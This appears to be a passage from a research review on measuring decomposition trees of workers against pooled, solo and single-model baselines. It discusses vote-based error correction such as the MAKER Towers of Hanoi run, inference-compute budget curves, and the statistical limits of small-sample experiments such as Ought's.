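When *s* is only slightly larger than β, this amount is very large, so the tree should consist of a few strong workers. The tree's advantage then appears only at large budgets, where the edge may no longer be small and the rule may not apply.

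The comparison with one agent also leaves out the pooled baseline, which is stronger. If the same 81 workers sent their answers directly to one place at the same fidelity, a single vote would be right about 79% of the time and use about 83,000 tokens. It would be more accurate than both the tree and the single agent in the example, and use fewer tokens.

Liu and colleagues argue that trees become useful when there are too many messages for one language model to read. But a 200,000-token context window would hold 2,000 messages of 100 tokens each, far more than 81. And if the messages are only votes, an ordinary program can count any number of them. The argument for a tree is much stronger when the messages contain evidence that somebody has to read and combine, but the mathematical model uses majority votes, which don't describe that work.

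The evidence for the rule is also mostly mathematical. Liu and colleagues checked the boundary between growing and fading signals by simulating trees of five-way votes, with 50,000 runs per estimate. The simulations agreed with the theory, which confirms the calculations for workers who behave exactly as the model assumes. Liu and colleagues also see the same patterns in Kim and colleagues' measurements of agent teams, but they don't estimate γ, ρ or β for those teams. They describe the model as a way to diagnose which constraint matters most, which is a reasonable use for it.

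### What a tree of votes leaves out

The model's main omission is decomposition. It never creates sub-questions, so every worker at the bottom of its tree answers the original question. This makes the tree a pooled baseline that counts votes in stages. In the school-trip tree, the workers at the bottom don't vote on whether coach or train is cheaper. One finds the price of a coach and another finds a rail fare, so neither can outvote the other's mistake.

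Liu and colleagues also analyse workers who send numerical estimates, and suggest that an estimate could stand for what a worker learned from a subtask. But the nodes in that version average the estimates, and averaging the price of the coaches with the price of the train would not show which is cheaper. The root worker has to understand how the two answers relate to each other. The model doesn't represent that ability, or the ability to choose good sub-questions.

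Whether agents share votes or information also matters in practice. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four copies of a Qwen model that passed on facts did better than one agent with all the information and the same budget, but a majority vote could overrule the only agent with the right answer. A factored tree sends facts upwards, so a low growth exponent for majority votes is weak evidence against such trees.

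The model is more useful for studying repeated work inside a decomposition tree, such as a vote among three workers who all look up the same rail fare.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used repeated votes in this way on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

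The MAKER system gives each move to a new model call, whose prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The call returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next step.

If each vote is independent and right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the right answer wins a step with probability

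1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power *n*, the number of steps. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle with votes that are right 99% of the time.

| Required lead, *k* | Chance of a perfect run | Average number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | Practically zero | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 34% | 3.2 million |
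| 4 | 99% | 4.3 million |

Each extra vote of lead makes an error at a given step about 99 times less likely but adds only about one vote per step. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If *c* is the cost of one vote, the expected cost of the whole task is approximately

cnk/(2p − 1),

which grows in proportion to n ln(n) for a fixed chance of success. A task with a billion steps would need a lead of six instead of four for a 95% chance of success, so a thousand times as many steps would cost about 1,500 times as much.

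The cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call. For *m* steps per call, Meyerson and colleagues divide the cost above by p^(m−1), because a vote counts towards the right answer only if all *m* steps are right. At 99% reliability per step, using ten-step calls would cost about 10% more than using one-step calls, while using 1,000-step calls would cost about 23,000 times as much.

The formula favours the smallest pieces a little too strongly, because it assumes that a ten-step call costs ten times as much as a one-step call. Every call also has to process the instructions and the current position. Ten-step calls would do this a tenth as often, which could easily save more than the extra votes cost. The case against 1,000-step calls is much stronger.

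In the actual run, MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and a lead of three, and it made every move correctly. In earlier research that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, and almost never with more.

The votes had to be nearly independent for this to work. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. In the full run, some steps were much harder than others, and one needed 18 votes. In the sample wrong answers for that step, the model read the wrong end of a list of disks and treated disk 14 as the top of a pile that had disk 2 on it. If most calls had made that mistake, more votes would have confirmed it, and this step would have ruined the run. MAKER reduced the risk by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer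 than 750 tokens, since these were more likely to be wrong.

Voting at every node would also help the tree of 10,101 workers. With 99% reliability and a lead of three, it would raise the chance that every node is right from 10^−44 to about 99%, for roughly three times the labour. But for large trees, rare questions that mislead most workers are a much bigger problem than random slips. If one sub-question in a thousand were like this, a tree of this size would contain about ten of them on average, and the chance of having none would be about 0.004%.

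Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition, so the million-step result is little evidence about whether a model can find one. Every prompt contained the complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. They say that they were testing execution and leave finding good decompositions to later research. A short program could also solve the puzzle. Like Ought's experiment with the lambda calculus, the run shows that small pieces of work can carry out a known procedure, though this run was far longer.

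The MAKER experiment was also not an equal-cost comparison. MAKER used at least three million calls, and Meyerson and colleagues did not give a single agent the same budget to check its work or restart from its last correct position. An agent that could save its position and clear its context after each move would work much like MAKER. The experiment is still strong evidence that errors need not accumulate when the steps are small and a vote can correct each one.

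They also ran a small experiment in which the model had to find its own sub-questions. GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into two simpler tasks, up to five levels deep, and voted on each split and each answer. As the number of votes required to win increased, the success rate reached 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. This is closer to a real test of factored cognition, but the baseline was a single agent without a matching budget. A full tree of that depth has 63 nodes, and a target of three votes means sampling at least five candidates at each, so one problem could take more than 300 calls. The model had also almost certainly seen well-known ways of splitting up multiplication in training.

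## Measuring the budget curve

To plot a budget curve, an experimenter can enlarge a tree in four ways, each of which is a different experiment. The table shows how each way roughly doubles the maximum labour of a tree with depth 2 and branching 2, like the school-trip one.

| Change | Nodes | Maximum labour | What better accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 70 minutes | |
| One more level | 15 | 150 minutes | Workers can usefully split the bottom questions again |
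| Three sub-questions per worker | 13 | 130 minutes | Two sub-questions left out something useful |
| 20 minutes per node | 7 | 140 minutes | Longer pieces of work are better |
| Three answers to each bottom question, with a vote | 15 | 150 minutes | Random slips at the bottom were spoiling answers |

Doubling the time per node relaxes the limit on each node, so it doesn't test the factored cognition hypothesis. Repeating answers keeps the limit but measures the benefit of voting, so it should have its own curve.

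That leaves depth and branching, and the node limit also restricts branching. If a worker needs two minutes to write each sub-question and read its answer, a ten-minute limit allows five. A tree with five sub-questions per worker has at most six nodes at depth 1, 31 at depth 2 and 156 at depth 3. Beyond six nodes, the tree can only grow by getting deeper. The experimenter should record the shape of each tree as well as its cost, because accuracy might stop rising when growth switches from branching to depth.

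### Fixed and flexible budgets

The simplest experiment gives every question the same budget. Let a node-unit be one node's full limit, which is ten minutes here. Suppose that 50 of 100 questions need one node-unit each and the other 50 need seven each. With four units per question, or 400 in total, the trees answer only the easy half. If workers can move time between questions, they can use 50 units on the easy half and 350 on the hard half, and answer all 100 questions with the same total.

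In its July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR distinguishes the relationship between spending and score under a fixed budget per task from the one under an average budget, where spending on each task varies with difficulty. Results from one kind of experiment therefore don't belong on the other's curve. Varying the spending also depends on people recognising hard questions early, which they may do badly. If spending can vary in the tree, it must be able to vary in the baselines too. For example, a pooled baseline could use extra workers only on questions where the first few disagree.

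An experimenter can mix budgets at random without judging which questions are difficult. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about pairs of AI agents. If trees score 20% with one unit and 80% with seven, giving a random half of the questions one unit and the other half seven would score 50% at an average of four units. Giving every question four units is then a poor use of the money if the trees score only 40%.

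For the main curve, it is best to fix the budget for each question and let workers divide it within the tree, as they did in Mosaic. This keeps the comparison simple and still lets workers give more time to harder sub-questions.

### METR's measures of score against expenditure

Besides the expenditure horizon, METR's review covers several measures that each reduce the agent's and the human's score curves, s_A(x) and s_H(x), to one number. The table applies some of them to the invented tree that always needs four times as many hours as one person.

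| Measure | Tree | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed expenditure of 64 hours | 60% | 70% |
| Expenditure at a fixed score of 60% | 64 hours | 16 hours |
| Slope between 16 and 64 hours, per doubling | 7.5 points | 5 points |
| Score once gains fall below 2 points per doubling | Not reached by 1,024 hours | 75% |
| Human-equivalent expenditure of the tree's 64 hours | 16 hours | |

Comparing slopes only over the same range of budgets can mislead. The tree scores lower than the person at every budget but improves faster between 16 and 64 hours, because it is gaining the points that the person gained at smaller budgets. Between scores of 45% and 60%, both gain 7.5 points per doubling of the budget. An experimenter should therefore also compare slopes over the same range of scores.

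Human-equivalent expenditure is the amount a person would have to spend to match the agent's score at budget x, or s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)). Measuring it requires human scores at many budgets. A simpler version uses one human score, such as the result of 40 hours of work, and records only whether the agent beats it. The invented tree would fail that test if given 64 hours, and the result wouldn't show by how much. METR also defines the largest saving from using the agent, the maximum of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x. This tree never saves anything, because it always needs more hours than the person to reach the same score.

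A curve can also flatten because it is close to 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a plateau on an ordinary graph, but a tree with thousands of nodes may work only at the higher rate. METR suggests replacing a success rate *p* with −log₁₀(1 − p), which is 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%.

### One long run or separate runs

Running each tree once with 16 units and recording its best answer after one, two, four, eight and 16 units takes 16 units per question, compared with 31 for separate runs at those five budgets. METR warns that the two methods give comparable results only if the early part of a run doesn't depend on what participants expect to happen later.

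In a decomposition tree, the size of a worker's budget almost certainly changes how she works from the start. A worker at the root with 16 units might send out broad sub-questions and have no answers after spending four. With only four units, she would have asked narrower questions and had something to report. Using her progress four units into the longer run to estimate a four-unit budget would therefore make small budgets look worse than they are and the curve look too steep. METR recommends telling people and agents their budget and how their work will be scored, although it says the size of this effect is unclear.

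A person working alone has the same problem. She could write down her best guess every ten minutes, but the interruptions might slow her down, as they did for people adding up receipts in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

The pooled baseline doesn't need separate runs for each pool size. Its workers never see each other's answers, so any four of 16 workers make a valid pool of four. The experimenter can collect 16 answers once, draw many random groups of each size and average the results of their votes.

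Scores from long runs can also be too high because the best score so far partly reflects luck, as METR found in its NanoGPT runs. If a program's running time varies with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5% faster than average, and the best of 100 about 2.5%. The best answers therefore need to be retested before they are plotted on the curve.

The horizontal axis can also be wrong if it counts only tokens. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, so a graph of score against tokens would have left out most of the spending.

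### Curves for current models

The most careful recent measurements are in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with up to 30 million tokens per run. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five times without. Each run used a single agent rather than a tree of agents, so the results are most useful for estimating how strong a full-context baseline might be.

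The table shows the average gain from extending the usual published budget to the experiment's limit. It also compares one long run with ten short ones at the same total limit. In the last two columns, a set of ten runs counts as a success if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Budget increase, tokens | Gain, points | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
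| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on software tasks are small partly because of where the table starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research programme, reports a gain of about 25% on these tasks between one million and ten million tokens. Most of that gain came at budgets lower than those at which the table starts.

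McFadyen and colleagues read their curves within runs. If run *i* ends with a best score of *s_i* and first reaches it after *κ_i* tokens, its curve is

S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise.

A curve of the best score so far can never fall. Even without feedback, a model gets full credit if it finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission instead, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then moved away from it. A tree has to return one answer, so an experimenter should score that answer rather than the best one any node produced.

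Ten short runs beat one long run on average at the maximum budget, but on three of the benchmarks they needed a lot of tokens to do so. Ten runs overtook one at roughly 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Each attempt at a long task needs many tokens before it achieves much. A pooled baseline with a tight node limit would probably do badly on such tasks, which would make it easy for a tree to beat. The newer models also gained less from splitting their tokens among ten runs, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. One long run therefore becomes the more important baseline as models improve.

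The 28-point gain on HealthBench needs more caution because some of it may come from grading errors. A language model graded the answers, and its scores often differed substantially from those of two stronger judges. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they go equally in both directions. They do cancel in an average, but counting a success if any of ten runs passes a threshold favours runs whose scores are too high.

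### Plateaus and unfinished runs

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the final doubling of the budget adds less than 0.3 points, equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. The rule is clear but too sensitive for their sample sizes. With 100 questions and five runs each, one success in the final doubling adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a single run can decide whether a curve counts as flat. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so one such success adds 1.7 points.

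Why a run stopped matters as much as the stopping rule. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a judging model rated at least three submissions in a row as essentially the same. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98.1% of runs ended this way and 1.9% used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, 34.5% used up their tokens. A flat curve for the exam therefore mostly shows that models had settled on an answer, and is weak evidence about what they could do if they kept working through all five million tokens.

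A run that uses up its tokens is correctly counted as a failure at that budget, but it might have succeeded with a larger one. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Its tests included a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit on shorter cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14.

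AISI concludes that a score on a rising curve is only a lower bound on capability. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it examines. Both findings can be right if newer models level off at higher token counts. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment on FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores leveled off early, while the later models mostly kept improving.

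Readers often cannot check this from published results. Of the 61 sources of benchmark results that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not state how many times the model attempted each task. An experimenter should report both, along with the share of runs that used their full budget and the reasons the others stopped.

The questions also have to stay the same at every budget. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates using more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks. If an experimenter saves the hardest questions for the largest trees, accuracy may stay at 50% even though the trees are getting much better.

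### Repeated sampling with and without a checker

Repeated sampling produced some of the earliest long budget curves for language models. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had models attempt the same problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. If *c* of *N* attempts are correct, the chance that a random group of *k* contains a correct one is

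1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two correct answers among 16, for example, a group of four has a 45% chance of including at least one.

On 128 math problems from the MATH dataset, Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tested three ways to choose a final answer from these attempts: majority voting, taking the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one more problem. In the detailed results, all three methods level off at around 100 attempts, fewer than the several hundred given in the abstract.

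When a reliable test can identify correct answers, coverage is the share of problems solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, as judged by the projects' own tests. Five attempts by this model fixed 29.6% and cost about a fifth as much as one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fixed 26.7%.

Coverage means very little for a question like the school trip. Once one person answers "coach" and another answers "train", one of them is right and coverage is 100%. The pooled baseline should therefore use a vote, unless the tree also has a way of checking answers.

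Imperfect checkers can also distort the curve, because a checker that is reliable enough for single answers may be too unreliable for a large pool. If a checker accepts a proportion *f* of bad answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of *N* bad answers is 1 − (1 − f)^N. McFadyen and colleagues estimated *f* at 0.05% for their judge on Humanity's Last Exam, which gives a 0.5% chance for ten bad answers and 4.9% for 100.

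Brown and colleagues also found that coverage curves for models in the same family tend to have the same shape on a logarithmic scale, with weaker models' curves shifted to the right. A weaker model therefore needs roughly a constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach any given level of coverage. An experimenter can check whether a tree has the same kind of constant overhead by shifting its curve sideways to see whether it fits the solo baseline's.

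### A worked design

The design below uses people as workers, a node limit of ten minutes and budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 node-units. Every question goes to the tree and all three baselines at every budget. The full-context model's budget in dollars equals the cost of the people's time, assuming they earn $30 an hour.

| Node-units | Tree | Pooled baseline | Solo baseline | Full-context baseline |
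|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 1 person | 10 minutes | $5 |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 2 people | 20 minutes | $10 |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 4 people | 40 minutes | $20 |
| 8 | 80 minutes | 8 people | 80 minutes | $40 |
| 16 | 160 minutes | 16 people | 160 minutes | $80 |

With one unit, the tree and both human baselines are each one person working for ten minutes, so all three human curves start at the same point. The pooled baseline needs only 16 answers per question, because the experimenter can reuse them for the smaller pools. For the four larger budgets, the trees need 30 units in total, and so do the soloists. That makes 76 units, or 12 hours and 40 minutes of labour per question.

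Forty questions would take about 507 hours, more than ten times the labour in Ought's relay. The number of questions needed depends on how small a difference the experiment has to detect. Nobody should work on the same question twice, so the experiment needs at least 50 people. The experimenter assigns them at random and tells them their budget in advance.

Before the main experiment, the designers should spend the same number of hours improving each method on a separate set of practice questions, then stop making changes. Kapoor and colleagues show how much this matters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, retrying GPT-4 with gradually more randomness was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents they tested, one of which cost over 50 times as much. In another test, tuning a question-answering system's prompts for cost as well as accuracy cut its running cost by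 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. A 53% saving is worth slightly more than doubling the budget, so unequal tuning could move a curve by a whole step in this design.

The experimenter should also write down the stopping rules beforehand:

- When time runs out, the worker submits her best answer, and a blank counts as wrong.
- A worker may finish early, but the experimenter records the time used as well as the time allowed.
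- If someone drops out, a new worker takes over that piece of work, and the lost time counts towards the cost.
- The number of questions stays fixed, whichever method is ahead.
- If the tree gains at least five points between 8 and 16 units, every method also gets a run at 32.

The last rule prevents the experimenter from extending only the curve that looks promising. The table lists the main possible results and what each would mean.

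| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The tree never beats the pooled baseline | Splitting these questions is no better than repeating short attempts |
| The tree beats the pool but levels off below the solo baseline | Splitting helps, but ten-minute pieces can't replace longer work here |
| The tree stays a constant multiple behind the solo baseline | Short pieces can replace long work at a predictable price |
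| The tree needs a growing multiple of the solo budget | Large trees may be too expensive to run directly |
| The tree overtakes both human baselines and keeps rising | Strong support for the hypothesis within the tested range |
| Every method is nearly perfect with four units | The questions are too easy |
| Every method is still guessing with 16 units | The questions are too hard for these budgets |

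The full-context model's results need a separate interpretation because it is a different kind of worker from the people in the tree. If it beats the tree, nobody with such a question should pay for a tree of people, but the result is little evidence about whether people can split up their thinking. If the nodes are model calls instead, the full-context model is the direct test of whether the thinking can be split up, and a person working alone serves as the price comparison.

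If the tree's curve levels off, the experimenter should check how much of the budget the workers used. Suppose trees with a budget of 16 units use only nine on average because the workers can't think of more sub-questions. Raising the budget to 32 units probably wouldn't lift the curve, but training the workers to ask better questions might.

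## What small samples can and cannot show

The design with five budgets and 40 questions takes about 507 hours of labour, but each point on its curves averages 40 results. If the true accuracy is 70%, chance alone can move a point by 14 percentage points in either direction. Actual experiments are of a similar size, although their totals make some look much bigger.

### Questions, not judgments

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on only 49 claims in its film-review experiment. The experiment was meant to measure how often a tree reaches the right verdict, and a tree reaches one verdict per claim, however many judges work on it. The unit of analysis, or what counts as one independent result, is therefore the claim. Another thousand judgments on the same claims would make the 49 verdicts less variable, but would reveal little about how trees would do on new claims.

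Counting judgments instead would make the results look far too precise. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is less than two points for 2,722 independent results, but 13 points for 49.

The same mistake is common in tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reanalysed results for Anthropic's models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the margin of error. The margin nearly doubled on MGSM, a set of school maths problems that each appear in several languages.

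The size of the correction depends on how closely related the questions are. If each source supplies *m* questions and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, the variance of the average score grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated a ρ of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems with many variants of each template. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the design effect is about 7.7, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 unrelated ones. Software tasks from the same repository are much less alike, so 40 tasks from two repositories were still worth about 26 chosen at random.

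Ought avoided most of this problem by writing each claim about a different review. But Ought's employees wrote the claims, and the same people judged many of the trees, so the results are not fully independent. No judge saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a claim, but many judged several steps of the same tree. Under a scoring rule that relies on the lowest judgment, one habitually pessimistic judge could cause many true claims to score badly. The number of independent results is probably a little lower than 49.

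### Can the film reviews rank the two depths?

The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the average follows a normal curve. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, such intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and did worse with fewer. If a system gets every question right, the interval shrinks to nothing, as if there were no uncertainty left. Miller recommends the usual interval, which works well for tests with thousands of questions. For experiments with trees, it is better to follow Bowyer and colleagues, who recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For a proportion *p* of *n* results, the Wilson interval is

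[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

At depth 1, the judges were right on 33 of 51 claims, which gives an interval from 51% to 76%. At depth 2, they were right on 34 of 49, which gives 55% to 80%. Treating the two sets of results as separate samples puts the change from depth 1 to depth 2 anywhere from a 13-point loss to a 22-point gain.

The results therefore aren't enough to rank the depths. They also don't show that the second level is useless, because the interval still includes a gain of 20 points, which would be a great success for decomposition.

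### Choosing the scoring rule afterwards

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because Ought fitted its scoring rule to the data at each depth. The table shows the depth-2 results under the fitted rule and three others that Ought reported.

| Percentile of judgments | Threshold | Accuracy | Claims right, of 49 | True claims accepted, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.69 | 34 | 10 |
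| 1st | 29% | 0.67 | 33 | 9 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.59 | 29 | 12 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.55 | 27 | 6 |

Accuracy varies by 14 points across the rows, about three times the difference between the depths, even though the judgments are the same in every row. Under the last rule, the trees get only two more claims right than someone who rejects every claim.

Picking the best rule on the same data that measures its accuracy overstates that accuracy. Suppose ten scoring rules would each be right 60% of the time on new claims. If their results are independent, the best of the ten on a sample of 49 claims will score about 71% on average, purely by luck. Real rules use the same judgments, so their results are correlated and the bias is smaller, but Ought searched a grid of percentiles and thresholds. Both depths benefited from such a search, though not necessarily by the same amount, so the bias may not cancel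 when the two depths are compared.

An analyst could reduce the bias using Ought's published data. For each claim in turn, they would choose the rule using the other 48 claims and apply it to the one left out. The 49 verdicts would give a fairer estimate of how well a tuned rule works on new claims, although the interval would be as wide as before.

Ought had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but abandoned it because the new setup was too different. It also adjusted the judges' instructions along the way and didn't fix the number of judgments per step. It calls the analysis exploratory and lists the lack of preregistration as a flaw. Trying many rules is sensible in exploratory work, as long as the next experiment tests the chosen rule on new claims. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI evaluations, asks researchers to state which analyses they planned in advance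 and how they handled flexible choices and early stopping.

### How many questions a comparison needs

An experimenter can calculate in advance how many questions it takes to detect a given difference. The calculation needs the significance level, usually 5%, and the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, usually 80%. If two methods have true accuracies p₁ and p₂ and answer different questions, each method needs about

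n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions.

Asking both methods the same questions usually reduces the number, because a hard question then counts equally against both. Let *d* be the share of questions that exactly one method gets right, and δ the difference in accuracy. Miller's formula for paired results then becomes

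n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

The table applies both formulas, with *d* at 20%.

| True accuracies | Different questions, per method | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| 65% and 75% | 326 | 149 |
| 65% and 69% | 2,165 | 973 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, needs slightly more questions, about 155 and 980. The difference in the second row is close to the one Ought observed between the depths, so confirming it would take about 20 times as many claims as the experiment had, even with pairing.

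With 49 claims, Ought had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points between depths if each was tested on a separate sample. If both were tested on the same claims and disagreed on 20% of them, the detectable difference falls to about 17 points. Twenty percent is about ten claims, and one depth would have to do better on at least nine of them for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Ought's published totals don't show how many claims the depths disagreed on, but the full data should.

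The assumption of 20% disagreement is reasonable for two arrangements of the same model. In the comparison by Tran and Kiela, the single model and the sequential team disagreed on 17% of questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on 13% with Qwen3-30B. With Qwen3-30B, the single model alone was right on 96 of the 1,175 questions, and the team alone on 60. The difference is 3.1 points, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. If each system had answered a separate set of 1,175 questions, the margin would have been 3.5 points, and the difference would not have been significant. Pairing does not reduce the margin of error if the methods' successes are unrelated, which might happen if entirely different questions are difficult for a tree and a single model.

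The two-proportion formula can mislead when observations are related. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of flattery by chatbots, used a similar calculation to plan its sample and found that distinguishing 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition. It treats that number as a rough guide, noting that the calculation assumes independent observations and that its repeated measurements were not independent. An experimenter who used the number of judgments as the sample size in this formula would make the same assumption with much less justification.

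Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. In his example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, but the correlation he assumes should give 727. The example also leaves out the random variation in a model's answers. Including it would raise the number to about 3,600 if each model answered each question once, so his advice still holds.

Some of the human evidence for structured collaboration is near the limit of what its sample can show. In the critique experiments by Wen and colleagues, critique of critique beat a vote of equal effort by an average of 4.5 points over five tests of 64 questions each. If the two methods disagreed on 20% of the 320 questions, the margin of error is nearly five points. Critique of critique did better on all five tests, which makes a real advantage more likely, but its size is very uncertain.

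Much smaller samples are enough for very large effects. If trees solved eight of ten hard problems and people with the same budget solved none of another ten, chance alone would produce a result this uneven less than once in a thousand experiments. A single success can also be informative when luck can't explain it, as with the million correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi. It proves the method can work on that task, but is little evidence of how often it would work on others.

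### Large trees or many questions

Budget curves are especially hard to measure because larger trees leave less money for questions. The table shows what 100 hours of labour can produce if the trees give the right answer 70% of the time.

| Hours per tree | Number of trees | Margin of error | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 points | 60% to 78% |
| 2 | 50 | 13 points | 56% to 81% |
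| 5 | 20 | 20 points | 48% to 85% |
| 10 | 10 | 28 points | 40% to 89% |

If total labour is fixed, spending ten times as much on each tree makes the margin of error about three times as wide. The curve is therefore least precise at large budgets, where a plateau would appear and where the tree might start to outperform one person working alone. Keeping the margin at nine points for trees of one, ten and 100 hours would take 11,100 hours, 90% of them for the largest trees.

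The baselines have the same problem. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, timing two people on each of 50 tasks that each take 32 hours would require over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That would pay for only the solo baseline at one budget, and none of the decomposition trees.

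With 40 questions, the five-point gain that triggers extra runs at 32 node-units is a difference of only two questions, so luck could easily produce or hide it. This does little harm because every method gets the extra runs, but such a gain would not itself be evidence that the curve is still rising. Detecting it reliably would take about 620 questions, even if the comparison used the same questions and outcomes differed on 20% of them. The full design would then take nearly 8,000 hours.

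Fitting a line to all five budgets makes better use of a small sample than comparing neighbouring points. With 40 questions, accuracy around 70% and independent results at each budget, the gain from one doubling has a margin of error of 20 points. The average gain per doubling, estimated from the fitted line, has a margin of about 4.5 points. Forty questions could therefore show that accuracy rises with budget if the gain is more than about five points per doubling.

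Small samples could not show whether the curve flattens as the budget grows. Testing for a plateau requires comparing the gain over the last two doublings with the gain over the first two, and that comparison has a margin of error of about 35 points. Using the same questions at every budget reduces the margins of error, but a plateau remains much harder to detect than the average slope. Since the plateau is the result that matters most for iterated amplification, this is a serious obstacle to testing the hypothesis with people.

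One sensible compromise is to run small trees on every question but run trees at the largest budget on only a random subset. The subset has to be random because choosing promising questions for the largest trees will make the curve look steeper than it is. It is also better to spend the budget on new questions than on repeated trees for the same question. If the questions' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance of the estimated average success rate is one-third larger with two trees on each of 50 questions than with one tree on each of 100.

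### The relay's four solved problems

The relay players solved four of 40 problems. The Wilson interval for that success rate is 4% to 23%, while the usual formula gives 1% to 19%. The success rate counts every unfinished chain as a failure, so the Wilson interval applies only to relays with the same mix of long and short chains.

Leaving out the unfinished relays would be worse, because the slowest relays are the least likely to finish, so the average time over successes is too low. The four successful relays took at most 2.4 times the estimated solo time, and an analyst who looked only at them would conclude that handing over work every ten minutes causes a fairly small slowdown.

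Studies of people working alone often make this compromise. *Think Fast* (2026), which compares language models with people by the length of the tasks they can complete, used only correct attempts to estimate how long people take. That excluded about a third of its 733 attempts. The same method would exclude nine-tenths of the relay's problems.

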